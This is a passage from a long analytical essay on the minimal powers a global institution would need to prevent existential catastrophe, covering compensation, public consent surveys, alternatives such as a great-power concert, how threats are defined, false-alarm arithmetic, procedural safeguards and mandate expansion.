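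Some states would also need compensation. Suppose a ban is worth 10 to each of 100 states, and complying costs one state 16 and the others 4 each. The first state would lose 6 by joining, but the others could pay it a total of 7 and keep almost all of their gains. The payment depends on the cost of complying rather than on how rich the state is, so it is not redistribution in the usual sense. But compensation gives every state a reason to exaggerate its costs, so the institution has to be able to check them. The Montreal Protocol's fund handles this by paying the extra costs of particular projects.

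The bill could be very large in the "easy nukes" case. Bostrom calculates that if his surveillance tags cost about 140 dollars per person a year, supplying the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. But in a country with an average income of 700 dollars, the tags would cost a fifth of national income. That country could not pay, and leaving it out would put the rest of the world at risk.

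Money cannot compensate a state for everything it gives up. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations and assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. If a weapon protects a state, compensation for giving it up has to include protection, which requires the same guarantee needed to prevent war.

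### Whether people would consent

Bostrom says the necessary capacity need not rely only on fully legitimate means. That is plausible in a short emergency, when a government with enough force could shut down a laboratory whatever people thought. But an institution that has to last for centuries depends on many people who could quietly refuse to cooperate, such as customs officers who have to search the right crates and soldiers who may have to act against their own country.

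*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) measured public support for a world government by surveying more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together hold 54 per cent of the world's population. The main surveys ran online between 2018 and 2021. Each person read one randomly assigned description of a world government, so differences in support between the groups come from the descriptions. People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

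The first group read about a world government without any details. The second read about one that would represent people through free elections or other forms of participation. The third read about one with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Other groups read versions that combined these last two descriptions or used the coronavirus as the example.

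| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Limiting the mandate raised support by 18 percentage points when each country counted equally, and by 11 when larger countries counted for more. Making the government democratic, with no stated limit on its mandate, raised support about as much. Doing both raised support only 1 to 3 points more than doing either alone, so the two seem to be largely substitutes as ways to win public support. An institution with a limited mandate might therefore do without a world parliament. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports a related survey consistent with this, in which most people did not regard present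 global governance as highly undemocratic.

This result calls for caution because the limited version still covered world poverty, which made it much broader than a minimal set. Its description also changed two things at once, by giving the world government a purpose and by promising that states would keep their other powers, so we can't tell which one people liked. Nobody read about foreign inspectors, higher energy prices or an army that could defeat their own, and support would probably have been lower if they had.

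The United States was the only country where a majority opposed the democratic, limited version. Fifty-five per cent of Americans who gave an opinion rejected it, while 70 per cent rejected a world government described without details. Almost a third of the American sample gave no answer. Support in Russia, at 56 per cent, was among the lowest in the other countries. Ghassim and Pauli found less support in more powerful countries. Their results undermine the common claim that people everywhere reject world government, but are less encouraging about the few states that could block one.

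### Other ways to be safe

More than one minimal set of powers could prevent existential catastrophe. Bostrom's two remedies for "safe first strike", intrusive inspection and an international nuclear arsenal, lead to different sets. The choice for one danger also affects what the institution needs for the others, so solving each problem separately and combining the answers is not a reliable way to find the smallest set. Suppose that preventing war requires a strong international force, and that either this force or very intrusive inspectors would be enough to prevent a nuclear breakout. Someone who looked only at the breakout problem might choose inspectors to avoid creating the force. But an institution that also has to prevent war needs the force anyway, and can then do without the most intrusive inspections.

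Other sets of powers do not require a global institution. Bostrom thinks that, for this purpose alone, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on the world in a dire emergency. It could act quickly, because it would not need anyone's agreement. He warns that ordinary treaties can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

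But the superpower would be reliable only while its own government wanted to act. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Nobody could restrain a dominant state that was itself running a reckless technological race or producing a large share of emissions. Dante argued in the fourteenth century that a universal monarch would keep the peace because a ruler who owned everything would have nothing left to want. Even if he was right, the period before that point would be very dangerous, since every rival would be in decline and would have the usual reason for preventive war. This route also fails to limit power, because it gives one government all the powers it removes from the global institution.

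A concert of great powers would be less frightening. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to consult one another about threats to the peace, and France soon joined them. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in August 1830, representatives of the five powers were meeting in London by November, and they agreed to make Belgium an independent, neutral state. The Dutch king did not accept the settlement until 1839. The great powers avoided war with one another until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia.

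Such a concert needs no army or taxes of its own and can move quickly when its members agree, but it can do little when one of them is causing the danger. It may also not last. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that leagues between states were "profitable for the time they last", and this applies to a concert too. If a modern concert had a 1 in 39 chance of breaking down each year, it would have only about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a century. Nuclear weapons may make governments more careful than they were in 1854, but they would also make a breakdown far worse. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan of 1713 tried to make a league of European princes permanent by obliging all of them to fight any member who defied its decisions. Such an obligation would make a concert more reliable, but it would also turn it into an institution with binding authority.

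Smaller states would have particular reason to object, because a modern concert of great powers might use its position for purposes unrelated to survival. Members of the Concert of Europe sent armies to crush revolutions in Naples and Spain in the 1820s.

Defensive technology is the most attractive alternative because it can remove a vulnerability that would otherwise need policing. Bostrom supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He would promote systems that detect outbreaks or secret weapons programmes, and discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. If everyone had effective protection against airborne viruses, a government would have much less reason to watch every biologist.

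The risk depends on how long a danger exists before there is a defence against it. Suppose a new weapon carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence arrives. The total risk is 41 per cent if the defence takes five years and 19 per cent if it takes two. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. That was very fast by past standards, but it would be far too slow for a virus that could cross the world in weeks and kill most of the people it infected.

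A defence may also be impossible. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and he says relying on defences is not a complete solution where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Some defences create new dangers. A missile shield could make a state willing to strike first, which is partly why the superpowers agreed to limit such shields in 1972. Vaccines and cheap clean energy don't have this problem, because protecting one state with them does not threaten another.

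Defensive technology is therefore the least dangerous of these alternatives, but it is slow and uncertain. A dominant superpower is probably the fastest and the most dangerous. A concert is easier to create than a strong institution but too fragile to rely on for centuries. None of them is clearly enough to deal with every danger on Bostrom's list, though good defences could make some of the harshest powers unnecessary. The table assumes that the world has chosen an institution and that no such defences exist yet.

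| Power | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Binding settlement of great-power disputes, with a guarantee | Required | Mediation cannot protect a declining state from a rising one |
| Inspection of listed weapons and technologies | Required | How intrusive it must be depends on whether the institution has its own arsenal |
| Binding limits on dangerous technologies and catastrophic pollution | Required | States gain by leaving the cost to others |
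| Secure funding | Required | A levy or endowment could pay for inspectors; an army would need much more |
| Trade penalties | Conditionally required | Where other pressure is too weak |
| Compensation | Conditionally required | Where a state cannot afford to comply or would lose by joining |
| The institution's own nuclear arsenal | Conditionally required | Only if inspection alone cannot deal with breakout |
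| Making states watch individuals | Conditionally required | Only if individuals can easily cause mass destruction |
| Emergency limits on travel | Conditionally required | During an outbreak that could be catastrophic |
| Protection for people who report violations | Conditionally required | Where inspectors cannot find out in other ways |
| Suppression of smaller wars | Conditionally required | If the war could draw in great powers or pass the threshold itself |
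| Trade and monetary policy | Dispensable | Control of dangerous goods is enough |
| Decisions about who may settle where | Dispensable | Emergency travel limits are enough |
| General redistribution | Dispensable | Paying for compliance is enough |
| A general mandate over human rights | Dispensable | A narrower rule against concealment is enough |
| Control over forms of government | Dispensable | Imposing it on a great power could start a catastrophic war |
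| General taxation | Dispensable | A levy tied to the mandate, an endowment or contributions from states can replace it |
| A world parliament | Dispensable | A limited mandate won about as much support in the survey |

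## Who decides what counts as a catastrophic threat

Most of the powers an institution would need apply only to dangers above a certain level. The institution could limit dangerous technologies but not harmless ones, and keep great powers out of a small war only if it might spread. Someone has to decide which technologies and wars qualify. A treaty can list them, as the Montreal Protocol lists gases, or it can state a general standard, such as "threats to human survival", and leave someone to apply it.

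With a list, states know exactly what they are agreeing to, but the list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. A treaty drafted in 1930 to control the most destructive weapons would have listed poison gas and battleships, but not uranium. A general standard would have covered uranium, but it might also cover falling birth rates or an unpopular religion, because someone can argue that almost anything affects human survival. Whoever applies the standard decides whether the argument is good enough.

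The Chemical Weapons Convention combines an open standard with lists. It forbids states to keep any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, and it lists particular chemicals whose peaceful uses states must declare and inspectors may check. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not on the lists, although a Russian chemist had revealed the programme behind it in 1992. The open standard already made the weapon illegal and required any member that had it to declare it. But members did not have to declare peaceful work with the same chemicals, such as research on antidotes, or open that work to routine inspection. In November 2019 members agreed to list the group, and the change took effect in June 2020. The convention worked fairly well despite the gap because its open standard covers only weapons, while the strictest checks on peaceful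 work depend on the lists.

### Judging one's own limits

A body that applies an open-ended standard also decides how far its own mandate reaches. Lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to determine one's own competence. Every institution needs some of it. Inspectors who had to wait for a court ruling whenever a government challenged their jurisdiction would rarely inspect anything. This power becomes dangerous when nobody can overrule the institution afterwards.

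The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no legal text could remove this danger. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency so extreme that normal law no longer applies. He argued that nobody can fully describe such emergencies in advance, so a constitution can at most specify who may act in one. In his view, that person decides both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and so has the real power even if someone else governs in ordinary times.

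Germany soon provided an example. Article 48 of its constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament cancel them. When parliament cancelled one in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, he used the same article to suspend civil liberties, and they stayed suspended until 1945. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. His politics are no reason to dismiss his argument, but he assumed that the same person declares the emergency and acts on it.

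Unlike a national government, an institution that exists only to prevent catastrophe has no ordinary business for emergencies to interrupt, so an unchecked power to declare them would determine everything it did.

### What courts read into a charter

Even a carefully limited institution can gain powers that are not in its charter. In September 1948, members of the armed group Lehi killed the United Nations mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The UN Charter did not cover whether the UN could claim compensation, both for itself and for the victim, from a state responsible for such an attack, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice.

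In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled that the UN could claim compensation for harm to itself and to its agents. It held that an organization has the unstated powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". The UN sends people to dangerous places, and an agent who had to depend on his own government for protection might lose his independence. The UN also could not work properly if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim.

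In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, the American judge objected to letting the UN claim compensation on behalf of victims. He argued that the UN had only "delegated and enumerated powers", and he would have implied a further power only if the UN needed it to use one that the Charter expressly gave. This disagreement matters much more for an institution whose duty is to prevent human extinction than it does for compensation, because almost any power might be essential to that duty. Under the majority's reasoning, the institution could claim authority over schools if it thought they were producing people who would use a black-ball technology. Hackworth's test would require it to show that it could not carry out its inspections, or use some other listed power, without controlling schools. A narrow charter should state his test expressly, since judges might otherwise apply the majority's.

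The Court later showed that implied powers have limits. In 1993, the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The assembly reasoned that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, that prevention was therefore the only remedy, and that prevention required clear law. Each step is plausible, but together they would extend the WHO's work from health into the law of war.

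A UN agency may request an opinion only on a legal question that arises within the scope of its activities. When WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be legal, the Court found that the question fell outside that scope and refused to answer by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) relies on the "principle of speciality", under which an organization lacks the general powers of a state and has only the functions its members gave it. WHO could deal with the injuries from a nuclear explosion, but those injuries would be the same whether or not the explosion was legal.

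The principle of speciality had kept a health agency out of the subject of nuclear weapons, but on the same day the Court answered a very similar question for the General Assembly, which has a broader mandate. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether it would be illegal for a state whose survival was at stake, the extreme case that Schmitt thought mattered most.

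The European Union's rules are stricter. Under the principle of conferral, the Union has only the powers that its members have given it in the treaties, and the members keep the rest. If it needs another power to reach one of the treaties' objectives, every government has to agree. The Union's court can also strike down laws that exceed these powers. In 2000 it annulled a general ban on tobacco advertising that the Union had based on its power to improve the internal market. The judges found that banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols would not help trade.

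Conferral is the best of these models for an institution with a narrow mandate, but it depends on governments accepting the court's decisions. That acceptance is not completely settled even in Europe, where Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the European Union's court had exceeded its powers in a case about the European Central Bank.

### What the Security Council calls a threat

Article 39 of the UN Charter is the most important open standard now in use. It requires the Security Council to determine whether a "threat to the peace" exists. If the Council finds one, it can impose sanctions or authorize force. The Charter does not define the phrase, and its drafters rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final word on what the Charter means. John Foster Dulles, who helped negotiate the Charter, wrote in 1950 that the Council was "a law unto itself".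 In its 1962 opinion on the Congo expenses, the Court accepted that each UN body must, at least at first, judge its own jurisdiction.

The Council has used this freedom most boldly against terrorism. In resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it declared every act of international terrorism a threat to peace. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. Only four states had joined the existing treaty on terrorist financing by then, and the Council made many of the treaty's duties binding on all states with a single vote. It later used the same method for weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. Resolution 1373 has no end date. It also does not define terrorism, so governments can cite it when they prosecute peaceful opponents as terrorists.

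In resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, the UN Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The outbreak had killed about 2,600 people by then. The resolution mostly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions, and it imposed no sanctions. Stretching the standard to cover Ebola probably did more good than harm.

The Council was less willing to stretch this standard to cover larger dangers. It did not adopt a resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, after more than half a million deaths, partly because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning WHO. The Council then called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. The permanent members' interests can outweigh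 the number of people in danger, so an open standard does not guarantee that an institution will deal with the worst threats.

Outside checks on the Council are weak. In 1995, a defendant before the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued that the Council had no right to create the tribunal. The tribunal's appeals judges, who would have abolished their own court by agreeing, held that the Council's discretion had legal limits but that the Council had stayed within them.

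### An alarm without orders

States took the opposite approach in the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat any authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require a state to ban travellers, make vaccines compulsory or impose a lockdown (WHO, 2025). States included the clause in response to critics who claimed that the agreement would give WHO these powers.

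This is a useful way to draft a narrow mandate, because a court can hardly hold that a power to order lockdowns is essential to the secretariat's duties when the text expressly denies it. But a purely negative rule also withholds powers that an emergency may require. If an engineered virus were spreading, WHO could not use the agreement to order a reluctant country to close its airports. Other members could take that country to arbitration only with its written consent, and the agreement requires its implementation body to be "non-punitive". An institution meant to prevent catastrophe could use a similar clause, but would need exceptions for the few orders it needs to give.

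Under the agreement, a disease counts as a pandemic emergency only if it has spread widely across several countries, is overwhelming their health systems and is causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Under the older International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general decides whether an emergency exists after hearing a committee of experts, and may then issue recommendations, which states may ignore. This arrangement is the best practical answer to Schmitt, because the person who declares the exception gains almost no power by doing so. The director-general therefore has less reason to exaggerate a threat, but also has little means of stopping one.

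States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Negotiators have had to choose between a list of pathogens and an open standard. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the draft defines a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in general terms, then lists known pathogens and gives criteria for new ones. Most developed countries want the definition to say "including" these, which would leave room for others, while many developing countries want "comprised of", which would not.

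Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and relies partly on what delegates told it, but he quotes the draft text. He reports that some developed countries wanted samples of pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks, without promising to share vaccines during those outbreaks. Much of the dispute about the definition is therefore about who has to give what to whom, and a scientific panel would not resolve that. Governments negotiating a definition of catastrophic technology would likewise try to include their rivals' next projects and leave out their own.

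### Fifty false alarms

Even an agreed definition is of limited use if reviewers cannot tell which technologies meet it. Suppose one in 1,000 new technologies is catastrophic, and reviewers flag 99 per cent of the catastrophic ones but also 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 technologies, they would flag about 51, and only about 2 per cent of those would be catastrophic.

Banning all 51 could still be worthwhile. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so halving its output for a decade, roughly Bostrom's lower threshold, would cost over $500 trillion. If each mistaken ban cost $100 billion, fifty of them would cost $5 trillion. But if only one technology in 100,000 were catastrophic, the same review would lead to about 5,000 mistaken bans for every correct one, which together would cost about as much as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the rate, because nobody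 has yet invented a catastrophic technology. Whoever chooses the estimate therefore largely decides how much the institution will ban. This cost comparison also leaves out the chance that a mistaken ban stops a vaccine or a source of clean energy that would have made the world safer.

A second, independent review would remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and looked only at the 51 flagged technologies, it would leave three or four, each with a 28 per cent chance of being catastrophic. The risk of missing a catastrophic technology would rise only from 1 to 2 per cent. So a body that has to act early should respond to a first flag with a limited, reversible measure, such as a demand for information or a short pause, and keep bans for technologies that both reviews flag. In practice a second review would remove fewer false alarms than this, because experts who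 have read the same research tend to make the same mistakes.

There may not be time for a second review. Bostrom says people could even need protection against a danger before they see it clearly, for example if officials cannot explain the danger without teaching people how to cause it. He also expects that if easily made nuclear bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A public willing to accept that would hardly object to fifty mistaken bans.

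The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks much of this uncertainty is avoidable. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, when every technology depends on earlier ones and takes many steps of testing and improvement. He thinks researchers could map these connections, work out where the black balls are and leave them in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner faced with thousands of parts but not to a mechanic who knows roughly how they fit together. Bostrom had already partly conceded the point. His advice to slow dangerous technologies would make no sense if nobody could foresee their dangers, so he suggested imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour.

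If such a map showed that the catastrophic technology was one of a particular 50, reviewing only those would produce two or three false alarms instead of 50. But if the map was wrong and the catastrophic technology was outside that group, nobody would review it.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". Szilard then thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind the bomb, twelve years before Hiroshima. But a panel that deferred to Rutherford would not have counted the bomb as a threat.

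Ćirković answers the objection that mapping the threats is too complex with examples of experts who wrongly called something impossible, such as the philosopher Auguste Comte, who claimed that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. These examples also count against his plan, because experts who misjudge what is possible would draw a bad map. Even a good map would show attackers where to look, so the institution would have to keep parts of it secret, and outsiders would find it harder to check the decisions based on it.

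### What each safeguard costs in time

Drafters can limit an institution's discretion in several ways, but most slow the institution down. One is to put the list of threats in an annex that states can amend without renegotiating the whole treaty. Under the Pandemic Agreement, states must circulate a proposed annex six months before the meeting that votes on it. If they cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can adopt it. A technical annex can then bind every party that does not opt out within six months. The process therefore takes at least a year, and the state causing the danger can still opt out. Removing the opt-out would bind that state but would not remove the delay.

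Numerical thresholds are quick to apply when they measure something physical, such as kilograms of plutonium or the computing used to train an AI model. Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, can be measured only after the institution has failed. A treaty would instead have to set a threshold for the probability of such an event, for example 1 per cent. People disagree widely about such probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist saw a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the typical forecaster with an excellent record saw a 9 per cent chance. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. An institution could therefore determine whether the threshold was met by choosing which experts to consult.

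An emergency measure can take effect just as quickly with an expiry date, and the date keeps it from continuing by default after support for it has faded. Broad sanctions on Iraq outlasted their support, staying in place from 1990 to 2003, because lifting them needed a new decision that the United States and Britain could veto. But if renewal is also subject to a veto, a single permanent member can end a useful measure. In October 2017, investigators working for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed Syria for a sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which ran out the next month. Letting a supermajority renew measures, with no veto, would avoid both problems.

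Judicial review can be slow, but it can be much faster in an emergency. The International Court of Justice took just over four months to give the General Assembly an opinion in 1949, and almost three years to respond to a question from the World Health Organization. In 1999, one day after Germany applied, it ordered the United States to delay a German citizen's execution, although Arizona executed him anyway. An institution could therefore act at once and let a court confirm or cancel the measure within a month. The judges would need to see secret evidence and be willing to disagree with the institution about it. In 1962 the Court presumed that the UN is acting within its powers when it acts to fulfil its stated purposes. A court with that attitude would seldom overrule an institution whose purpose is human survival.

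Separating the body that identifies a threat from the one that acts on it is the most valuable of these safeguards, because both would have to make the same mistake before anyone acted on a false alarm. It also adds a delay. WHO declared Ebola an international emergency on 8 August 2014, and the UN set up its emergency mission six weeks later, on 19 September. If cases of a faster disease doubled every three days, they would grow more than 16,000-fold in that time. The same delay would hardly matter for a reactor that takes years to build. For fast-moving threats, the body that acts needs advance permission to take a few specified measures as soon as the other body identifies a threat.

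| Safeguard | Cost in speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List in an annex, amended by supermajority | About a year or more | The state causing the danger opts out |
| Numerical threshold | Almost none to apply; slow to revise | The number goes out of date, or depends on which experts the institution asks |
| Expiry date | None at first; a new vote at each renewal | A useful measure lapses, or renewal becomes a habit |
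| Outside judicial review | Months or years beforehand; none if it follows the action | Judges defer, cannot see the evidence or lack the power to enforce a ruling |
| Separate bodies to identify and act | Days to weeks | Both rely on the same mistaken experts, or the second ignores the first |

A treaty could combine these ways of deciding. If a scientific panel raised an alarm, the institution could demand information and order a 30-day pause, even for a danger not on the treaty's list. A court would review the pause during those 30 days. A longer pause would require a supermajority vote by states to add the danger to the list, though the institution could renew the pause while they prepared to vote.

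Renewals would be the weak point, because an institution that could renew a 30-day pause indefinitely could turn it into a permanent ban without ever asking states to vote. WHO declared the spread of polio an international emergency in May 2014 and was still extending the declaration more than ten years later. Its recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and there was always a defensible reason to renew them, even after 2021, when the world recorded only six cases of wild polio. The treaty would have to limit the number of renewals, even though a real danger might remain when they ran out.

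## Whether a narrow institution would stay narrow

An institution can gain power without breaking any of its rules by repeatedly renewing a temporary measure. This is an example of mandate expansion, in which an institution takes on new subjects in small steps that may each look sensible. Another danger is that an institution will acquire armed force for one purpose and someone will use it for another. The two dangers need different safeguards, because a court can strike down a regulation that goes too far but cannot stop an army whose commanders ignore its rulings.

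Some expansion is harmless. An institution that bans nuclear weapons keeps the same purpose if it later extends its controls to a new way of enriching uranium. In Kigali in 2016, the Montreal Protocol's members extended it to gases that their earlier ban had encouraged industry to use. A narrow institution has exceeded its design only when it takes on subjects where failure would not be catastrophic.

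### From coal and steel to a single currency

The political scientist Ernst Haas described how mandates grow in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. He called the process spillover. Part of it is practical, because states that cooperate on one subject find they cannot succeed without cooperating on another. The Community's members had abolished tariffs on coal, for example, but their railways still charged for freight as if a new journey began at each border. This made foreign coal expensive, so in 1955 the governments agreed to charge for a cross-border trip as a single journey.

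The other part of spillover is political. Companies, unions and parties begin to lobby a new body, and to expect things from it, once its decisions affect them. The West German Social Democrats voted against the Coal and Steel Community, but in 1957 they voted for the European Economic Community, which covered trade in general. A new body's officials also look for agreements that will give it more to do.

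The six founding members created the European Economic Community within six years of signing the coal and steel treaty. By 1999 it had grown into a European Union with a single currency. The original treaty expired in 2002, after 50 years, and the Union took over coal and steel, so the expiry date ended the first institution without reversing the growth that had followed it.

Part of this growth came from a clause, now Article 352, that lets the Union take an extra power if every government agrees. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) cites the clause as an example of an open-ended treaty. In 1979 the Community used an earlier version to protect wild birds, seven years before the governments signed a treaty that gave it a general power over the environment. Every government also had to ratify each new treaty, so the Union did not take these powers from unwilling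 members.

Spillover has been much weaker in matters of armed force. In 1952 the same six states signed a treaty to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later, and the Union still has no army. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's meetings for seven months, partly to stop majority voting from spreading. Haas himself wrote in 1975 that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete.

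An institution to prevent catastrophe would face the practical kind of spillover almost at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for instance, starts with limits on AI chips, but its mandate already extends to restricting research, because better algorithms would make the limits on chips useless.

### Open and closed contracts

Europe is only one case, but Hooghe and colleagues studied 76 international organizations over the period 1950 to 2010. They measured each organization's scope by counting how many of 25 policy areas it dealt with. *Measurement of International Authority (MIA)*, by Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, also describes the sample, which includes regional, cross-regional and global bodies.

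They distinguish two kinds of organization. A general-purpose organization, such as the European Union or the Andean Community, has an open-ended founding contract and covers many subjects for a limited group of countries. The peoples of those countries feel that they have something in common, so the countries can agree to cooperate before they know exactly what they will cooperate on. A task-specific organization has a contract that specifies one problem in advance. Its members need to share very little beyond an interest in solving that problem, so it can include anyone affected.

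The *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019) multiplies the score for how open-ended an organization's contract is by the organization's age, so that the contract's effect can grow over time. In this analysis, organizations with open-ended contracts tended to add subjects, while most of those with closed contracts stayed near their original task. This suggests that open-ended contracts cause mandates to grow.

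This is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow institution, but states choose open-ended contracts for organizations they expect to grow. So the contract may reflect how much members wanted an organization to grow, rather than determine how much it grows. A closed contract might not hold if the members, or a strong institution, wanted to go beyond it.

An institution to prevent catastrophe also fits neither type well. It needs almost every state as a member, and the world's peoples have little sense of community, which would normally call for a closed contract. But it has to deal with black-ball technologies that nobody can list in advance, which calls for an open-ended contract. The United Nations has nearly universal membership and a very broad mandate, but in most fields its members have kept its authority weak.

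### A farmer's wheat

The growth of the US federal government is a more worrying precedent, because a written constitution was supposed to limit its powers to a list. One item on the list lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1918 the Supreme Court held that this power did not let Congress ban goods made by children from trade between states, because making goods was not commerce. It overruled that decision in 1941.

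A year later the Court decided the case of Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had planted 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota allowed 11. He said the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court ruled against him because farmers who grow their own wheat do not buy any, and if many did the same, the national price would fall. Congress could therefore regulate one farmer's crop based on the combined effect of all such crops.

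The Court's reasoning is economically sound, and it also explains why the climate is a commons. A climate institution empowered to regulate "activities that substantially affect emissions" could use the argument about Filburn's wheat to regulate diets, housing and how many children people have. A mandate that covers only the sale of listed fuels and the largest sources of listed gases would be much harder to stretch.

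Courts can also resist an expansion of powers. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, the first time in almost sixty years that it had found a law beyond the commerce power. Congress passed the ban again the next year, this time only for guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, which nearly every gun has.

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that central power tends strongly to grow in federations, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and that crises often break down constitutional limits. The rise in US federal spending from about 3 per cent of GDP in 1930 to about 23 per cent in 2024 supports his argument, but much of the increase went on pensions and health care, which do not depend on the commerce clause.

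Canada fits his rule poorly. Its 1867 constitution gave the central government a power over "trade and commerce" that looks broader than the American one, but from 1881 its highest court, then in London, read the power narrowly. The provinces are now among the most powerful regional governments in any federation. The scope of a power therefore depends less on its wording than one might expect, and a good deal on who interprets it.

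### Institutions that kept to their task

Many international bodies have hardly expanded. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, founded in 1815, still deals with shipping on the Rhine. It has added rules on pollution and on boat workers' social rights, but it has not expanded into railways. The physics laboratory CERN has kept to fundamental research since 1954, and its founding convention bars it from work for military requirements.

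A body can also keep to its subject and still do something its founders did not intend. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to preserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. In 1982 its members voted to stop commercial whaling, though its mandate still covered only whales. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Similarly, an institution limited to nuclear materials could use its power either to manage nuclear energy or to abolish it.

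None of these bodies could have forced a great power to obey. The Rhine commission has no troops, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot make a state admit inspectors, and the European Union relies on its members' police. Their mandates stayed narrow, or grew with the members' consent, partly because the members could always refuse.

Of these cases, only the United States has an army that could coerce its members. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government defeated them in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Few people now regret that outcome, because the war also ended slavery, but it shows that a federation with enough force can decide for itself whether its members may leave. Most of the growth in federal power came after the war.

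### From disarming one state to ruling all

The argument that force acquired for one purpose could lead to tyranny has several premises:

1. To deal with a great power that keeps forbidden weapons, an institution needs enough force to disarm it.
2. An institution that can disarm any great power can rule all of them.
3. A charter cannot stop the people who command the force from using it for something else.
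4. Given enough time, somebody who wants to do so will command it.
5. A world tyranny would last much longer than earlier tyrannies, because it would have no rivals.

An institution strong enough to disarm any one state may still be too weak to rule all of them. Suppose five great powers each have a military strength of 20, and the institution has 30. It can defeat any one of them, but together they have 100. This protects them only if they keep their weapons and act together. If four of them stand by while the institution disarms the fifth, their combined strength falls to 80, then to 60 if they let it disarm another, and so on. Under Clark and Sohn's plan, in which the states disarm completely, the institution could rule all of them from the beginning.

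A charter cannot stop the commanders, but they need soldiers who will obey, and soldiers from many countries may refuse to attack their own countries. The quotas in the Clark-Sohn plan were partly meant to produce this reluctance. The same reluctance would hamper a legitimate operation against a great power.

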